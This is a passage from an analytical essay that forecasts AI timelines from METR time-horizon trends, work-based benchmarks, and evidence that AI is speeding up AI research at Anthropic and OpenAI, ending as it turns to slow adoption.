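| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

### Competing doubling times

METR's January data give very different doubling times depending on where the trend line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
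| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The 89-day figure is the least reliable. Only 11 models in the new suite had set a record when they came out, some of them before 2024, and METR gave no confidence interval for this trend. Most other estimates of the doubling time are a little slower. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project cut theirs in April from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, and Faisal reported 3.6 months, the latest figure in the press. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 METR post that introduced the measure, gave an estimate as fast as 89 days. It reported a doubling time of under three months on a separate set of real software problems, though the human times there were estimates.

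Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Such bias affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that changes every time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

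Multiplying the horizon by ten may also be much easier at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend that starts in 2024 includes this easier range, since GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of five or six minutes.

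A forecaster can check how much this matters by measuring growth only above the easy stretch. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. An estimate from two models is rough, but it suggests that the easy stretch explains only part of the recent fast growth.

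### When models outgrow the test

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the task suite it was using in May 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it can do, because the failures show the upper limit of the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Todd used Anthropic's own benchmark results to estimate a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours.

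A simplified example shows how unstable the estimate becomes. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a suite each take people 20 hours, and a model's success rate falls with task length as slowly as Claude Opus 4.6's does (b, the steepness of METR's success curve, is about 0.6). The model's estimated horizon is 20 hours if it solves five of the ten, 39 hours if it solves six, and 82 hours if it solves seven. Each extra success roughly doubles the estimate, which is equivalent to about four months of progress if horizons double every four months.

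A confidence interval whose upper end is several times the estimate, as with Claude Opus 4.6, is a warning sign that the estimate is unreliable. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Forecasters can then use the 80% horizon instead, because METR still has many tasks of that length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly disputes the claim that Mythos had "broken" the graph, arguing that the existing tasks leave plenty of room at 80%.

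METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

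Forecasters can estimate a recent 80% time horizon by converting from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam puts the converted horizon at 33 times the one he finds on OpenAI's real tasks, or nearly nine hours. A horizon of 3.1 hours in May that doubled every four months would also reach nearly nine hours in November. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the trend, but the conversion relies on past relationships between benchmarks rather than on timing a model on nine-hour tasks.

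### Whether progress has sped up

Choosing between the long trend and the recent one depends on whether the pace of progress really changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, which for METR's measure means a constant doubling time, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

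The curves were judged by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Each curve was fitted to the early models and its error was measured over the next six months, then the test was repeated with another model added. This guards against choosing a curve that follows the past closely but predicts badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change.

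The one-off jump is another reason to distrust the 89-day figure, because a trend line that starts in 2024 includes the jump as if it were growth that will continue. The 3.7-month estimate avoids this problem because both of its models are reasoning models, so about four months seems the best central value. The study is better evidence for a faster steady pace than for one that keeps rising, although several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch AI's data also fit a faster steady pace, with the ECI rising about 15 points a year since spring 2024, nearly double the earlier rate.

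Todd looked for a second acceleration in 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, he estimated that Mythos would reach about six hours at 80% success. METR's figure was 3.1 hours, and Naam puts it at four. Mythos didn't pass Todd's test, though it was a large improvement on Claude Opus 4.6.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. AI may not be improving as fast at law or management.

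### Tests built from paid work

Time horizons don't measure whether anyone would pay for the work. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task takes them about seven hours on average. Other experts compared AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

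The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

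Task length can't explain most of the difference between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. If success declined with length as slowly as it does for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, a model that succeeded 48% of the time at seven hours would still succeed about 40% of the time at 11.5. A more likely explanation is that GDPval tasks come with all the material needed and mostly require documents, slides and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve many more kinds of files and tools, and one unusable file can ruin the result. All these scores predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how much the tests differ than of what AI can do now. The Remote Labor Index seems the better guide for an end marker based on remote work.

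A percentage can't keep doubling, so a forecaster should extend the odds of success instead. A 2.5% success rate is odds of 1 to 39, which must double 5.3 times to reach 50% and another 4.2 times to reach 95%. If the odds doubled every four months from October 2025, AI would reach 50% in July 2027 and 95% in December 2028. The four-month doubling time is only an assumption borrowed from METR's trend.

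Neither score includes the cost of AI's work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has proposed a measure that does, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

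Six models started from a version that people had already improved many times. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. This is one unusual task, but it shows that a large research budget can still be better spent on a person than on a model.

### How long a horizon is long enough

Nobody can measure the horizon that AI would need to replace programmers, so the AI Futures Project's forecasters each estimate the 80% horizon at which AI would become an Automated Coder. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

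That model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so it provided no evidence about year-long tasks. The change is still defensible, because if a model is more useful than its horizon suggested, a model with a shorter horizon may be able to replace programmers. But another impressive or disappointing model could change the requirement again.

People also disagree about whether any finite horizon would be enough for AGI. Humans can keep a project going for decades. If AI matched them on tasks of every length, its horizon would in effect be infinite, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite. According to Todd, many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months.

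In an invented example, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The doublings never take more than 40 months in total, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. A forecaster can't tell this curve from a steady trend at first, because the second doubling is only 12 days shorter than the first.

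One of Todd's readers objected that a junior developer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code. This seems right, because the longer job needs different skills, such as deciding what to build, and practice at shorter tasks may not teach them.

For economic purposes, a finite horizon may well be enough. Companies divide long projects into pieces and review the work along the way, so few employees work for a year without feedback. People also fail at long projects. If professionals complete only 60% of the year-long projects they start, requiring AI to complete 80% holds it to a higher standard than they meet. Very long horizons are also ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that AI can finish a three-year project with a manager's usual guidance, or that it can do so alone.

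### From three hours to a work-year

Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is about 2,000 hours of working time. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in May 2026, the time needed is

doubling time × log₂(2,000 / 3.1)

which is 9.3 doublings. The three-year requirement is 6,000 hours and takes 10.9.

| Requirement | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
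| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

Tripling the requirement delays the date by about five months at the fastest growth rate and 11 months at the slowest. The growth rate matters more, since the fastest and slowest rates give dates more than three years apart for a one-year requirement. Kokotajlo changed both assumptions in April. On this simple trend, cutting the requirement brings the date forward by six months, and shortening his doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings it forward by 14 months.

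If doublings started at four months and got 10% faster each time, AI's time horizon would reach a work-year in June 2028, a year earlier than with steady doubling, and become infinite in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. His model also lets AI speed up AI research, which is one reason to expect an earlier date than steady doubling gives.

In its 2025 post, METR estimated the spread of such a forecast by making 10,000 random changes to its data and recalculating when AI would reach a one-month horizon. This spread reflects noise in the measurements but not uncertainty about the horizon required, which a forecaster has to add by judgement. The dates in the table are for AI that can do long software tasks, and AGI could come later.

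### Where the trend parts from real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin thinks we can therefore learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Lee points out that in real workplaces, tasks depend on other tasks, goals change, and people may disagree about whether a job was done well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's curve to these figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend.

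The 80% horizon is much less encouraging, rising on the same curve from only about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. These figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data. Naam also gets 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and finds that the gap between real work and the benchmark is widening. A widening gap is the sign to watch for, though researchers may also be giving better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

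A work-year is 12.9 doublings from the October 2026 starting point of 16 minutes. AI would reach it in January 2031 at four months per doubling, or in about 2047 at 19 months. Both dates are probably too late for the Automated Coder, because Kokotajlo set his requirement on METR's scale and his group already expected real work to be harder. Applying that requirement to real work counts the difficulty twice. If reliably doing a month of real work were enough, AI would reach that level in November 2029 at four months per doubling.

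The success rate also affects how useful an AI is without supervision. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an AI's attempt takes an hour and a half. If the AI succeeds half the time and the person redoes the failures, the average total is still three hours, so the AI saves no time. At an 80% success rate, it saves 54 minutes on average. A 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to usefulness only where checking is quick.

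A widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons suggests that AI is attempting longer tasks without becoming much more dependable. In the first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. The ratio was six for Claude Opus 4.5 and ten for Claude Opus 4.6. Between those two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half.

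Requiring 99% success wouldn't solve the problem, because the test isn't reliable enough. If one task in 50 is broken, a perfect model scores 98% and seems to have no 99% horizon.

METR's sample is also too heavily weighted toward software to represent other work. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. When success varies this much between kinds of work, a forecaster needs a separate horizon for each. METR's horizon for software is 40 to 100 times longer than its horizon for visual computer use, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both double every four months, AI will reach any given horizon in visual computer use about two years after it does in software.

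## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

A trend line assumes that AI research will keep producing improvements at about its past rate. But AI now does part of that research, so better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI, which can then take over more of the research. If this loop is strong, every date forecast from a simple trend is too late. If it is weak, AI's help may only make up for improvements getting harder to find, and the old trend will continue.

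### When the loop compounds

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and each round of research doubles the amount of work AI can do. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 75% as long. When the first round takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and all the rounds together never take more than 48 months. If each round instead needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 25% longer, so progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research.

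Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the labour with the same chips raises output only 1.41-fold, so the round that needs 1.5 times the work takes 6% more time instead of 25% less. If the company also has 50% more chips, the round takes 13% less time. Whether the same AI sets off an explosion can therefore depend on whether the company keeps adding chips.

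Good research judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If a team has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month and five of them lead to improvements, an AI that chose experiments well enough for ten to succeed would double progress with the same hardware. An AI that only wrote the code faster would help less, because the team would still have to wait for the experiments to run.

The work that people still do can also be a bottleneck. If it makes up a fifth of the research and can't go faster, research speeds up at most fivefold.

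### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson combines these forces in a model of the transition from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The model's most important input is the gap between the two systems, measured by how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second one. The other inputs determine how fast AI developers cross the gap, and include growth in spending on chips, improvements in chips and algorithms, how quickly returns to research diminish, and how much the tasks still done by people hold back the rest. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research, which speeds up progress across the gap.

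Davidson's central estimate for crossing the gap is about three years. As an invented illustration, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes 13.3 doublings to cross. At 3.6 months per doubling, or tenfold growth a year, that takes four years. If AI's help cuts the average doubling time to 2.7 months, it takes three.

At 2.7 months per doubling, a 100-fold gap takes a year and a half to cross and a million-fold gap takes four and a half years. Nobody has measured the gap, which is one reason Davidson's estimate has such a wide spread. The crossing is faster if investors spend heavily on chips once AI has shown its worth, and slower if chip factories can't keep up or a few research tasks are hard to automate.

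The estimate starts from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, so converting it to a calendar date requires deciding when that point was or will be. A forecaster who puts it at the end of 2026 gets a median of about the end of 2029 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters had to guess how strong the loop was from company statements. The METR assessment that changed so many forecasts in November was the first outside study of the question with extensive access to a leading company's data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

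METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Its staff also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x, and they disagreed among themselves.

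The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't cover different ways of doing the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that these give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier results were understated, some of the 1.9x probably comes from an artificially low starting rate. Under either explanation, 1.4x is arguably the better number for forecasting the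 whole field.

Unreleased models also affect the result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a 1.7x acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three of these newer systems, which finished training between July and October and which outsiders can't test.

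METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. This attribution is a judgement, and is much less well supported than the 1.9x figure. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

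METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it says it isn't confident in the current one.

Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted case is stronger than the published one, and may be right. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*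 (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two if it has roughly doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

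Effective compute grows partly because companies use more chips for training and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If the number of chips grows at the old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Algorithmic progress also depends on both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4x to 9x.

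The relationship can be written as

pace = 1 + s × (√u − 1)

Here u is the labour uplift (how many times faster AI makes researchers), and s is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms. The table sets s to a half and two-thirds, the values that reproduce Cotra's 3x and 2.5x.

| Labour uplift | Pace if algorithms give half of normal progress | Pace if they give two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
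| 1.5x | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 10x | 2.1x | 2.4x |

Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of fast progress, researchers have made the easier improvements, so keeping the same pace takes more labour. She ends up at an uplift of about 10x, with wide uncertainty. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which helps much more than hiring ten times as many people, because people get in each other's way.

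A forecaster can use the formula to check METR's estimate. If Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast with AI, AI could explain a 2x acceleration. If they work only twice as fast, AI explains an acceleration of 1.2x or 1.3x, and the rest of METR's figure has some other cause or isn't real.

### What the staff say

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported being up to 12 times as fast with the latest internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that the number fits her estimate well. But according to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person working faster doesn't necessarily mean the company does.

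In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey of this kind for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR then ran its own survey. Respondents' median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because some of the extra work may not be needed. METR (2026) saw reasons to doubt even these estimates.

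Code counts look more objective, but it is hard to infer productivity from them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if each line is as good as before, the increase implies a total uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a big one because AI tends to write more code than a task needs.

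Anthropic had earlier claimed a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests making such a claim precise by asking whether the company would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely, but says believing in it would radically shorten the writer's forecasts.

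OpenAI asked its researchers a question much closer to this one, which was how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. A separate question asked the same about headcount. The median answers in OpenAI's report on research acceleration were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. The headcount answer implies that researchers think six people with agents do about as much as ten without them, which is an uplift of 1.7x. If labour and compute are equally important, the compute answer implies 1.4x. On Cotra's reasoning, uplifts that small would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 20%.

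This survey is some of the best evidence against a large effect, because respondents had to weigh AI against resources they value. But it is only a survey, and it concerns OpenAI's tools, not Anthropic's latest internal models. Researchers also differ widely in how much AI they use. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If a few heavy users do the research that matters most, the median answer understates the effect on the company.

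### Coding uplift as a forecasting method

Before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project preferred to anchor its Automated Coder forecast on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The method, explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtracts one from the uplift because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help. It then estimates how quickly the result doubles and extends that trend to the level expected of an Automated Coder.

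METR's survey can serve as an example in place of the missing data, although it measured the value of work, not coding speed. Respondents put the uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. In these figures, the uplift minus one rises from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling every seven months, and then to 1.5 in the second, doubling every 20 months.

Suppose that engineers are now three times as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them 17 times as fast. The speedup minus one then has to rise from 2 to 16, which is three doublings. That would take 21 months at the respondents' past rate and five years at the rate they expect. This method doesn't require deciding what time horizon is long enough, but it needs a trend in a number that people can only estimate by introspection.

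### From METR's estimate to dates for automated research

Using METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project put the acceleration attributable to AI at 1.7x in November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A simple calculation gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives 0.72, which added to the original pace of 1 is about 1.7.

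The group had not expected this in August. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November. By the 1.7x figure, AI progress is also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when there would be a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to an all-human research team.

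| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | AI's judgement keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising as it has recently | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
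| Davidson's toy model | AI can speed up its own progress through software alone | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Only simulated histories that match 1.7x in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

Research judgement gives two dates only two months apart, one from the forecaster's single best guesses and one that allows for uncertainty about them. The ECI method gives December if the forecaster trusts the staff's self-reports for the past year, and July if the forecaster assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until 12 months ago.

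The toy model in the table is separate from Davidson's larger model of the passage from 20% to 100%. The toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can improve its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra chips. That date is useful only to readers who accept this assumption.

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it lets further automation speed up progress. It runs the group's existing model many times and keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress as much as METR's estimates imply. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks,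 will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the six methods' dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's self-reports, and one error could shift most of the dates together. The automation-level method also assumes that the last research tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. The labour-uplift method uses the staff's own estimates instead of the benchmark, and it gives the latest date even though people tend to exaggerate such gains.

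Another problem with filtering is that it treats the 1.7x as a fact, even though the model had considered it very improbable. A forecaster surprised by a measurement could instead doubt the measurement. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the acceleration is at least 1.7x, and thinks METR's report was ten times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1 to 24 to 10 to 24, which is a probability of 29%. Someone who started at 20% would end at 71%.

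The group has good reason not to start at 4%, since it believes its model was wrong and is looking for the cause. But its search is still preliminary. Until it knows which part of the model failed, there is little reason to trust the model's predictions for the period between now and SAR.

### The case that the loop is still weak

Anthropic's statements were more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi.

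These statements conflict with METR's less than they seem to. The August report compares research with AI to research without it, and an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x is also less than 2x. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2x. Brinsa reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

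The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this test, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold. McCandlish said in November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and where it stood against its policy.

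A sustained doubling would need more than one fast year. If a company trains an unusually large model, scores jump once and then progress returns to its earlier rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warned that this might be true of Mythos Preview, which reportedly belonged to a new tier of larger models, and that the gain might be temporary. METR is confident that training compute did not accelerate, which counts against this as an explanation of the whole year, but its evidence is mostly not public. thezvi concedes that the public data could still fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Only the results from unreleased models rule that out.

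AI can also speed up research without the acceleration sustaining itself. In the example of research rounds, AI could make the current round much faster, but each later round could still take longer than the last because it needs more work and the chips for experiments are limited. The size of today's speed-up therefore doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. The most useful evidence would be whether the speed-up keeps growing when the supply of chips doesn't, which a comparison of one year with the period before it can't show.

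Naam goes further and argues that the forecasts no longer match reality. His main evidence is the slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks. Between June and October, it fell further behind both *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend. If AI were close to running research by itself, that horizon should be growing quickly. OpenAI also says people are still central to its research.

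His argument is strong against early dates for SAR but weaker against METR's estimate. He says he uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published the kind that OpenAI has. An assistant that fails often can also save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot, so research can speed up a good deal while the reliable horizon stays short. But with SAR, nobody would be there to spot the failures. A forecaster who accepts both sets of evidence should expect faster progress now but be sceptical that full automation will follow within months.

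The evidence suggests that AI is causing an acceleration of about 1.2x to 2x. The benchmark results and the polls support the upper half of that range, while OpenAI's trade-off questions and METR's all-developer figure support the lower half. If AI causes 80% of the all-developer acceleration of 1.4x, it accounts for an acceleration of 1.3x. A reasonable central value for the field is therefore 1.3x, though 1.7x is a serious possibility for the fastest company.

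### What a faster pace does to a forecast

To apply an acceleration, the forecaster first works out how long the remaining progress would take at the old pace. Suppose the answer is five years. At a constant 1.7x, it takes

5 / 1.7 = 2.9 years

or just under three. If the pace keeps changing, the forecaster adds up the progress made in each period until the total reaches five years' worth.

| Pace of progress | Time to make five years of progress |
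|---|---|
| Old pace | 5.0 years |
| Constant 1.3x | 3.8 years |
| Constant 1.7x | 2.9 years |
| Starts at 1.7x and rises by 0.5x a year | 2.2 years |
| Starts at 1.7x and doubles every year | 1.6 years |
| Starts at 1.7x, but the extra 0.7x halves every year | 4.1 years |

A rising pace shortens the wait further. In the row where it doubles every year, progress in the final months is about five times the old speed. In the last row, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so most of the time saved is lost. All three changing paths start at 1.7x, so METR's estimate for October 2026 fits them equally well, yet their dates differ by up to two and a half years.

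A forecaster has to measure the five years at the pace before the acceleration, which for METR's estimate means the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. A trend fitted to Anthropic's scores from the past year already includes the speed-up, so dividing by 1.7 would count it twice. The four-month doubling time for time horizons comes from models released in 2025, so it mostly avoids this problem. On that trend, AI reaches an 80% horizon of one work-year in June 2029, which is 31 months after November 2026. A 1.7x speed-up shortens those 31 months to 18 and moves the date to May 2028. A 1.3x speed-up moves it to November 2028.

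Faster AI research shortens only the part of the wait spent on research. If three of the five years go to research and the other two to businesses reorganising around the result, a constant 1.7x research speedup cuts the total to 3.8 years, not 2.9.

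## Allowing for slow adoption and deliberate pauses

The adoption lag is the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and the economy using it for that task. If an AI could do every bookkeeper's job, for example, firms would still have to buy it, connect it to their accounts, decide who answers for its mistakes and wait for old contracts to run out. A forecaster whose end marker depends on use has to add this lag to the capability date.

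Slow adoption also means that the value of AI can keep growing after its capabilities stall. Just over a fifth of American firms use AI. If models never improved again but that share rose to four-fifths, roughly four times as many firms would use it, and many would also find more uses for it.

### The case for a lag of decades

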